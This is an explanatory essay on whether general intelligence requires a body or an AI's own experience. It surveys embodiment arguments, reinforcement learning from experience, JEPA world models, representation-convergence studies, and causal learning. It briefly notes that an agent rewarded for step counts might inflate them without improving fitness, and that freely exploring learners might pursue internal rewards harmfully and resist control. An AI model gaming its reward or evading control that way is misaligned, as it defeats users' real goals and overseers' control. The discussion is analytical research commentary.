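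Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, and to her they all seem to fall at the same rate. She can't tell from anything she observes inside whether she is accelerating or standing still in a gravitational field. Einstein concluded that the two are equivalent, and he built general relativity on this principle.

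Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced this idea. Newton's predictions were almost perfect, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. He thinks a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. Einstein arrived at those assumptions by drawing on what falling and acceleration feel like, and an LLM has no such experience.

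Zahavy recommends giving AI interactive world models rather than a robot body. These are simulations in which an agent can act, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable, and see what happens. He cites Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates environments a user can control. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

However, physicists had clues other than prediction errors. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a striking coincidence, and gravity that acted instantly at a distance conflicted with Einstein's earlier work. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could detect such a conflict. A few sentences are also enough to describe the elevator, so it isn't clear that only someone who has felt acceleration could think of it. Genie further weakens the case for a body, because its developers trained the first version on recorded videos of computer games. If a later version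 could supply what Einstein's imagination did, curated data would have been enough to build it.

Very few humans have made a leap like Einstein's, so an AI that couldn't make one might still have as much general intelligence as most people.

### Whether the known examples show that a body is necessary

Fellous and colleagues support their hypothesis partly by noting that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and Paolo and colleagues make the same observation. But all those agents are also alive, evolved and made of cells, so the same reasoning would show that intelligence requires DNA. It would even rule out the simulated bodies that Fellous and colleagues accept, since none of those agents has a simulated body.

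The existence of several intelligent species adds little evidence that intelligence needs a body. Apes, crows and octopuses may have evolved intelligence separately, but they all inherited bodies from a common ancestor. Natural selection can't produce a bodiless animal in any case, because it acts only on things that physically reproduce. So we would expect every evolved intelligence to have a body, whether or not intelligence needs one.

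Flight is a useful comparison. Every animal capable of powered flight has wings and flaps them. Aeroplanes showed that wings mattered but flapping was unnecessary, which nobody could have learned just by counting birds. In his workshop statement, the neuroscientist Blake Richards says birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction, and he expects brains and AI to share general principles in the same way. To show that a body is more like wings than like flapping, someone would have to identify something that intelligence requires and only a body can provide.

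Bakshi's July 2026 review concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate claim that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot provide. That claim is more plausible, but "cannot" may still be too strong. The research he cites suggests that humans build many concepts from bodily experience, as when people speak of "grasping" an idea, but it doesn't rule out a machine getting something equivalent from another source, such as video.

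### What a simulated body could provide

Whether a simulation would do depends on which claim about bodies is correct:

| Claim | Simulated body | Computer environment without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily activity is part of thinking | Probably, if the simulation responds realistically | Only for skills used in that environment |
| A body shapes the data a brain receives | Yes, as far as the simulated physics is accurate | It shapes the data too, but not into physical experience |
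| Staying alive supplies goals | Only if an artificial need is enough | Only if an artificial need is enough |
| Organisms find uses that nobody could list | No, if Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right | No, if Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right |

The accuracy of simulators is the main difficulty for the claims about activity and data. A robot hand trained on thousands of simulated mugs may still drop a real wet one if the simulator models wet surfaces poorly. Paolo and colleagues expect simulators to become as important for embodied AI as datasets are for LLMs, but they acknowledge that a system that excels in simulation may fail outside it.

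Goals are harder to judge. A programmer can delete any agent that runs out of energy, much as agents in the Kempner Institute's simulated worlds died when they failed to find enough food or water. This may be enough to give the agent a need, if a need only has to affect what the agent does. Someone who agrees with Ororbia would say it isn't, because the programmer can restore the agent from a backup.

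A physical robot wouldn't have to learn from inaccurate physics, but like a simulated agent, it wouldn't be alive, and its makers could save copies of its software. People who insist on a physical body therefore have to show that general intelligence depends on some detail of the physical world that simulators leave out. If their argument relies instead on what is special about living things, it rules out robots as well.

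## The view that a learner needs its own experience, but no body

In Held and Hein's carousel, the kitten whose vision failed to develop normally had a body but no control over where it went. This result fits the view that a learner has to act and observe the results, whether through a body or through software. Most people who hold this view think of general intelligence as the ability to keep acquiring new skills. They disagree about what a learner should start with and how much it can learn by watching.

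### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver worked on AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks. But if no one has proved a theorem yet, there is no human proof to imitate. They also argue that a learner that keeps improving will outgrow any fixed method of generating training data, but it won't outgrow its own attempts, because they improve as it does.

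Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then produced about 100 million more by attempting proofs and getting feedback from the checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

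AlphaProof has no body, so it is good evidence that a system can get far in mathematics without one. It is weaker evidence about learning from experience in general, because the rules it works under are known exactly and a failed proof wastes only computing time. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered many games but never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They think LLMs have now supplied the breadth those systems lacked.

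They want future agents to have a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A language tutor could then notice in March that the exercises it chose in January hadn't helped, and change its methods. Agents would act mainly through computers, for instance by running code or operating a telescope remotely. They would also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, and use it to plan. If a health assistant predicts that joining a gym will improve a user's sleep and it doesn't, the assistant can correct its model.

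On this view, an agent's reward should come from what its actions cause. Silver and Sutton compare an expert who judges a cake by reading the recipe with a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty. Both give human opinions, but only the second opinion depends on how the cake turned out. An agent that learns only from the expert can never discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly thinks will fail.

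Most users want more than one measurable thing. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines several signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and step count for "improve my fitness", and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This method would need far less human data than imitation does. People would still have to decide what to measure, and an agent rewarded for step counts might raise them in ways that don't improve fitness.

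Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained only on human thought inherits its mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits living in objects, and people corrected such ideas by running experiments. But a model can be trained on the results of those experiments, so the argument applies mainly to discoveries not yet made.

The developers of today's leading models already carry out part of this programme by using reinforcement learning in sandboxes. The largest difference is that Silver and Sutton want models to keep learning after release.

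### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they hope to create an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They explained why they think learning can never stop in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an August 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital.

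Their reason is the big world hypothesis. As Javed puts it in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. For example, a courier who can remember only 200 streets should remember the ones near her current route, and learn others when she changes districts.

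In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning theory, engineers can in principle enlarge an agent until it has more capacity than its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues instead made the agent part of the environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent built from some of the cells will always be smaller than the grid.

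They give the agent a goal they call interactivity. In their experiments, this is roughly how much the agent reduces its prediction errors by continuing to learn. To score well, it has to keep finding things it can't yet predict but could learn to. An agent that stops learning always scores lower than it could. But the measure rewards continued learning, so the result doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as winning at chess, would also need to keep learning.

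Sutton takes the hypothesis to mean that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake", because any program that generates the data will be tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data would teach it that. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving cars had learned mainly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had presumably kept comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent should do this for itself. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data ...* points out that the objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers.

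Faster computers may not bring an agent closer to learning everything about the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that faster computers also let the agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn. The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained on different data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If this convergence continued far enough, simulated worlds might match the real one so well that an agent trained in them could act in the real world without further training.

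How much the big world hypothesis matters probably depends on the task. The rules of chess stay the same, but a personal assistant's user changes jobs, moves house and makes new friends. Notes or a long context can help with changes like these. Javed thinks the weights sometimes have to change too, and gives the example of people who lost the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they couldn't walk, but over two or three years they learned to walk again by watching their feet.

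Sutton and Javed both allow curated data as a starting point. Sutton says prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. Neither insists on a body. Sutton says a learner could be a robot, but could also "live entirely on the internet", for example by directing data traffic and getting better at it.

### Watching before acting

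Yann LeCun gives observation a much larger role. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before leaving to start AMI, a company that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, because text is too narrow a source. By his count, a four-year-old has taken in more data by looking around than the biggest chatbot has from reading. LeCun therefore wants a system to learn how the world works from sensory data first, and then use what it has learned to plan.

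Much of that sensory data could be curated video, so the first stage of LeCun's plan is closer to the view that curated data is enough than his criticism of LLMs suggests. He and the people who hold that view disagree about which data to use and what a model should predict.

Suppose a video stops just as a glass falls off the edge of a table. A viewer can predict that the glass will shatter on the floor, but not where each splinter will land. A model that has to predict every pixel is penalized for getting those unpredictable positions wrong. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an embedding of the missing part, a list of numbers that describes it more abstractly. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) explains that the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, can then leave out details that are impossible to predict.

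*MJEPA* (2026) describes the version for video. Training hides large blocks of a video y, which leaves an incomplete version x. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta,\phi) = \big\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\rVert$$

The encoder E_θ turns the incomplete video into an embedding. The predictor P_φ uses it to estimate the embedding that a second encoder produces from the complete video. The double bars stand for the distance between the estimate and the second encoder's embedding.

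The danger is that the encoder could learn to give the same list of numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right and the error would be zero, but the embeddings would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. The operation sg, for "stop-gradient", makes it less likely by treating the target as fixed, so that training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The second encoder is also a slowly changing copy of the first:

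$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With m = 0.999, its weights move a thousandth of the way towards those of the first encoder at each step. These two measures usually work, but a constant output would still have zero error.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun replaced both measures in *LeJEPA* (2025) by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, R$$

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty R. R is small when the embeddings of many different inputs form an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud that spreads equally in every direction and is densest in the middle. As *Var-JEPA* (2026) describes, the method checks this with little compute by picking random directions and comparing the embeddings' spread along each one with a standard bell curve. The penalty is large if the encoder has collapsed, so that all the embeddings sit at a single point,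 or if they vary in only a few directions.

Balestriero and LeCun say this makes collapse impossible by design and works on new datasets without further tuning. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) disputes part of this. It finds that the embeddings of trained models don't form such a cloud, and that the penalty can be small even when they are far from it. The penalty also conflicts with the prediction term, and a new dataset may need a new search for good settings. The paper mainly disputes the explanation of why the method works, and it proposes a different penalty for the same purpose.

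To plan, a model also has to predict the result of each action it is considering, so that it can choose the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. Researchers have used V-JEPA 2, a later version of the video model, to plan robots' actions this way. But a detail that is hard to predict may still matter when choosing an action, and an encoder that drops it will make the planner worse. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) tries to keep more of the useful information by also training a robot's model to work out, from two embeddings, how far each joint has turned between them.

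### Switching between watching and acting

Dupoux and colleagues, who include LeCun, want a learner that combines learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B) and decides for itself when to use each. System A can give B compact descriptions of situations, predictions to plan with, and a measure of what is surprising. System B can collect better data for A, for instance by turning a cup around to see the handle. A controller, System M, connects the two systems with each other and with a memory of past events.

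System M monitors a few simple signals and opens or closes connections between the other parts. It doesn't process images or movement commands. Some of the signals concern the learning itself, such as prediction errors or uncertainty. Others come from built-in detectors, which can be very crude. Infants' preference for faces, for example, is little more than a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. If the learner has a body, System M also monitors signals such as pain or low energy.

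When a learner encounters a new kind of door latch, its predictions about the latch are poor, so System M lets B try things while A learns from the results. If the errors stop falling and somebody else opens the door, M can direct attention to that person. Later, M can disconnect the senses and muscles and replay the episode from memory, much as animals seem to do in sleep. In current AI development, engineers do M's job by choosing the data and deciding when to move from one training stage to the next.

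The three systems are hard to start up because each needs the others. System A needs the data that B collects, B needs A's descriptions, and M needs meaningful error signals. Dupoux and colleagues propose that an outer loop like evolution should set the starting state of A and B and all of M, which then stays fixed for the learner's life. People would write only the fitness function and the environments, which would start simple and gradually become more varied and less predictable. They argue that a learner whose controller, M, is fixed could still learn new ways of learning, as people do at school, because a fixed tendency to pay attention to teachers can be enough.

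Sutton's own design takes the opposite approach. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions. Sutton says nobody can specify the right abstractions in advance, because they depend on the agent's world. He also claims that no AI system has yet learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but Dupoux and colleagues cite MuZero, a DeepMind program that did this for Go and video games. Javed says, more carefully, that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself.

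Dupoux and colleagues present their design as a blueprint and describe several obstacles to building it. The simulated worlds would have to be realistic enough to teach something useful, yet run faster than real time so that the outer loop can get through millions of lives. These requirements conflict because realism takes computation. Researchers would also need different tests, such as counting the attempts a system needs to learn a new video game or the hours of speech it needs to learn a language. A system that explores freely is also harder to control, and it might pursue its internal rewards in harmful ways, as people with addictions do. The three researchers think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away".

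### Finding the first reward

The main objection to learning by trial and error is that a beginner may never succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, and the only reward comes at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, the first reward would take about three million years. Until then every attempt earns zero, so the rewards don't show which attempts were nearly right.

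Rewards carry little information even after the first success. If a learner succeeds with probability p, finding out whether an attempt worked provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand. Patel, in *Thoughts on Sutton*, makes a similar point about LLMs, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before they get a single reward. He thinks animals learn far more than this from an episode, because they also learn how the world works from everything they observe along the way. Sutton's design has a component for this kind of learning too, so the objection applies less to him than to anyone who would rely on reward alone.

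One solution is to pretrain the learner so that some of its early attempts succeed. AlphaProof started with 100,000 human proofs. Dupoux and colleagues describe simulated humanoid robots that first learned to predict sequences of movements and sensations, which made learning to walk by reinforcement easier. Pretraining is the best-tested solution, but the learner depends on records that somebody had to collect, and it may be slow to try anything they don't contain.

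Curiosity gives the learner a reward of its own before it gets one from the task. In a simple version, the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, e$$

where e is the error in the learner's prediction of what would happen, and β sets how much curiosity counts. A learner that has never opened the door still gets something for discovering that the latch moves. The weakness of this version is that a television showing random static would fascinate it forever, because static is always unpredictable. Rewarding a fall in the error avoids this, since nobody gets better at predicting static. Infants seem to do something similar when they look longest at sequences that are neither very simple nor very complicated. Researchers have had success with curiosity in video games, but Dupoux and colleagues say its use in robotics is still limited.

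Inherited structure can also reduce the number of things to try. Human babies start out short-sighted, and many of their muscles work together, so they see less detail and have fewer separate movements to control. An outer loop could give a machine similar advantages, but it also has to find a first success. If every learner in the first generation fails completely, they all have the same fitness and selection can't favor any of them. This is one reason to begin with easy environments. Engineers could also build in restrictions by hand, if they know which ones help.

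Pretraining and inherited structure are borrowed from the views that emphasise curated data and evolution, respectively. Of these answers, only curiosity comes from the learner's own experience, and so far it has worked mostly in games.

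## What can be learned from records alone

The four views differ first on how much sensory knowledge, such as which colours look alike, and how much knowledge of cause and effect records contain. Both matter mainly for general intelligence in the sense of breadth, since many tasks require one or the other.

### Colours, places and dates

A chatbot that places orange between red and yellow may be repeating a sentence from its training text. To find out whether a model has learned more than such sentences, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a word. They measure how far apart the activations for two colour words are and compare this with how different the two colours look to people. If the pairs that are close or distant in the model are also close or distant for people, the model's internal layout of colours resembles the human one.

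In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found such a resemblance in language models trained only on text. It was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result and report that the match in Abdou's study was better in larger models. They also built a layout from how often colours appear near each other in photographs, which roughly matched the one from text.

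Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a different method, a linear probe, on the Llama 2 language models in 2023. A probe turns the activations a for a place name into an estimate of its latitude and longitude:

$$\hat{y} = Wa + b$$

Researchers choose W and b using some places and then test the probe on others. Most of the geography has to come from the model, because the probe can only add up weighted activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used such probes to recover the approximate positions of places around the world, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. When they left a whole country out of the fitting, the probe placed it in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but in the wrong location. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, and that the probe had partly memorised how to convert that map into latitude and longitude.

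Ma and Narayanan describe these representations as "literal world models". That seems too strong if a world model has to predict the effects of actions, because someone can know where Lisbon is without knowing what happens when a glass falls. But the results do weaken Harnad's comparison with a dictionary that leads only to more characters, since the way people use words evidently carries a good deal of information about how the things they refer to are arranged.

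### Where models' word ratings differ from people's

People often write about colours and cities. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of knowledge in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales, and compared the answers with published ratings from more than 4,000 people.

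Seven of the scales measure qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Another six measure how much people experience it through a particular sense, including sensations from inside the body. The last five measure how much people experience it by moving a particular body part, such as the hands or torso. The models initially responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

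People don't fully agree with one another either, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as a benchmark. They counted the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed less with a person than another person would:

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
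| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

This method treats each scale separately, but people take several qualities into account at once when they judge similarity. They consider pasta more like noodles than like roses, even though pasta and roses both have a distinctive smell. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the scales of each type and compared which words were similar for the models and for people. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.2 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both, with no significant difference between sensory and motor. So although the match with people falls overall from abstract to sensory to motor knowledge, neither company's models follow that pattern very closely.

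Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because motor knowledge depends more on having a body. In support of the second explanation, they note that damage to the motor cortex makes it harder for people to process action words. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because developers could address the first problem by commissioning more descriptions of movement. The ratings also measure how strongly people associate a word with an experience, not whether they know what to do. A model could misjudge how much people experience "flower" with their torso and still explain correctly how to pick one.

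Xu and colleagues examined the effect of visual training by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text. The gains over the text-only models were larger on scales that people connect with vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. How strongly people connect a scale with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because a picture shows a good deal about how something would feel.

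However, the companies changed much else between these models besides adding images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4, so at least some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from better training in general. The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023, and current models might do better on all the scales.

### Whether text and pictures lead to the same place

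Sutskever called text the world "as projected by people", and a photograph is a projection of the same world by a camera. In the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that greater scale makes models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they are trained on text or images. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. If Huh and colleagues are right, a text-only model would have some visual grounding without receiving an image.

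Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn which things occur together. Under suitable conditions, the similarity that such a model assigns to two things a and b approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if a and b were unrelated. If cups and saucers occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, K is log 8. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one description and exactly one picture, and no two events share either. Cups and saucers then occur together equally often in the text and in the pictures, so a model would learn the same K from either.

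Different kinds of record, such as text and images, don't contain all the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Models trained on different kinds of record can therefore converge only on what the records share.

Huh and colleagues measured convergence between vision and language models using about a thousand captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picks the ten most similar images, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the fraction of the ten that match. More capable language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement or major differences.

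*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested larger collections and found that much of this agreement was coarse. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the agreement between text and images stayed steady. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

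Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was still well below that between two vision models, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

A larger model can also score higher without having learned anything more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks produce more similarity by chance under some measures. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the images and measuring how unrelated pairs scored. Afterwards, the trend towards a shared overall layout largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues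 reply that even these neighbourhoods were coarse, since they covered about 1% of a small collection.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain why such results can coexist. The hypothesis requires agreement by the strictest criterion, while overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest, so two models can meet the weaker criterion and still be far from sharing a representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one common measure, networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained language models were (0.612). A high score can therefore come from a shared design, although the study compared language models only with one another, not with vision models.

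Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by using better captions. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision models as their reasoning scores rose. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend continued when people had written careful, detailed captions. A model's score on a general knowledge test then had a correlation of 0.66 with its similarity to a vision model. The correlation was 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so clean and relevant captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with similarity to a vision model.

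With good captions, separately trained language and vision models had agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. They agreed more than the two halves of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on matching images and captions. But these tests also used about a thousand items and ten neighbours, so they don't rule out that the agreement is coarse.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a vision model can use what a language model has learned. For each word, they calculated the change in a language model's activations that most increases the chance of that word. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers that had never received text. They used the names of nearly 600 categories to find a rotation that turned the language model's changes into the classifier's, then applied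 it to 120 categories they had left out.

The transfer worked only partly. Adding the rotated change for a category raised that category's odds relative to the others about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own version, and transfer in the reverse direction reached 20%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so much of what carried over was only as specific as "some kind of dog".

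The classifiers had also learned from labels that people chose, and those labels mark distinctions that have names in English. Vision models trained without labels didn't match language models in this way. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred paired examples can connect two partly similar layouts, but not how similar the layouts would be if the vision models hadn't learned human categories.

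### People who cannot see or can hardly move

People blind from birth also learn about colour largely from what others say. In 2019, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. The two groups agreed substantially about size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people had found colour the easiest of these to put into words, so the blind participants can't have relied mainly on remembered descriptions. They seem to have worked out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was.

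A 2021 study by Kim and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. So blind people can lack particular facts about colour and still understand how colour works. An LLM may well know the facts, because its training text mentions yellow bananas very often, but lack that understanding.

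Children can also learn about sight without being able to see. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a young blind girl called Kelli. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands, because for her looking meant exploring by touch. She also understood that other people could see things from a distance.

Connecting one kind of knowledge to another may still take some direct experience. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. A 2011 study by Richard Held and colleagues tested children in India who were born blind, soon after surgery gave them sight. At first they could hardly match an object they had felt to one they saw, but they improved within days. Huh and colleagues cite this in support of their hypothesis. The rapid improvement suggests that sight and touch had compatible structure, and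 that the children mainly needed a few examples to link them.

But blind people have bodies and four other senses, and they learn language by talking with others about things that both can touch. These studies show that a person can do without one sense, but they don't show that text can replace all of them.

Studies of children with spinal muscular atrophy can help test how much movement matters. This genetic disease weakens the muscles, so some of the children never walk, but it usually leaves thinking unaffected. Many other causes of severe motor impairment also damage the brain. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported that 96 children and adolescents with the disease had general intelligence in the normal range. The adolescents had higher verbal scores than healthy people of the same age. In the same year, Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll described toddlers with the disease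 whose language was ahead of their age.

So walking and normal strength aren't necessary for language or reasoning. But most of these children can still look around, speak and use their hands a little, and they can get other people to act for them. A child who asks her father to roll the ball again and watches what happens is running an experiment, even though he moves the ball. These cases count strongly against the idea that intelligence needs an active body in the usual sense, but only weakly against the idea that a learner has to influence what happens.

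### Two causal stories behind the same observations

Influence matters because some causal questions have no answer in observations alone. To put numbers on the earlier example of a hand near a falling glass, take a collection of 100 photographs of kitchen tables. Some show a hand close to a glass, and some show the glass tipping over:

| | Glass tipping | Glass upright |
|---|---|---|
| Hand close | 40 | 10 |
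| No hand close | 10 | 40 |

Two possible explanations produce exactly this table. In the first, hands knock glasses over. A hand is close to the glass half the time, and the glass tips 80% of the time when a hand is close and 20% of the time otherwise. In the second, people reach out to catch falling glasses. The glass tips half the time for some other reason, and a hand is close 80% of the time when it tips and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

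That isn't a coincidence. With H for a close hand and T for a tipping glass, the rules of probability always allow

$$P(H,T) = P(H)\,P(T \mid H) = P(T)\,P(H \mid T)$$

The first product describes a world in which H comes first and T depends on it, and the second describes the reverse. Any table of two variables fits both, so a million more photographs wouldn't help us tell which description is correct.

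In the photographs, P(T | H), the probability that a glass is tipping given that a hand is near it, is 0.8 whether hands knock glasses over or people only reach for glasses that are already falling. An experimenter can find out which is true by placing her hand near glasses chosen at random, an intervention the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(H). If hands knock glasses over, P(T | do(H)) is 0.8. If people only reach for falling glasses, her hand makes no difference and the probability stays at 0.5.

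Observation can sometimes narrow down the possible causes. Video shows which event came first, which rules out the later event as the cause of the earlier one. It doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, such as a bump against the table that makes a hand jerk at once and a glass tip a moment later. Statisticians can also sometimes infer which of two variables affects the other by adding a third variable or by assuming something about how random disturbances behave, but then the conclusion depends on the assumption.

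### The kittens in the carousel

Held and Hein's carousel separated seeing from acting more cleanly than ordinary life does. In each of ten pairs of kittens, one walked and the other rode. The passenger could move its legs, but that had no effect on what it saw. The researchers kept most of the kittens in the dark until they were strong enough for the apparatus, then put them in it for about three hours a day.

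After about 30 hours, the walking kittens reached out their paws when they approached a surface, blinked at oncoming objects and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff (a glass plate over a drop). The passengers did none of this reliably. In terms of the previous example, a passenger had seen many changes but had no way to learn which ones its own movements would cause.

The passenger kittens in the carousel recovered within two days of moving freely in a lighted room. They may have needed so little active experience because passive viewing had taught them something they couldn't yet use. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens could learn to avoid a visual cliff without walking if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. So the passengers in the carousel may have stopped paying attention.

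The experiment is good evidence that animals learn to guide their own movements partly by moving. It is weaker evidence about causal knowledge in general, because nobody tested whether the passengers understood what makes other things move or fall.

### What a capable agent must know about causes

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, correlations without causal knowledge are not enough for every task. They showed that if an agent keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change, anyone who could see all its decisions under these changes could use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the surroundings. The model becomes more accurate as the agent's decisions get better.

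Suppose an agent bets on whether a glass is tipping. Someone starts placing hands near glasses at random and tells the agent so. To bet well, the agent must use a tipping probability of 0.8 if hands knock glasses over and 0.5 if they don't. An observer can find out which causal explanation the agent's behaviour fits by varying the payouts and seeing when the agent changes its bet.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under a large set of changes and must know what each change is. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables it concerns, just as betting on whether a glass will tip over doesn't affect whether it does.

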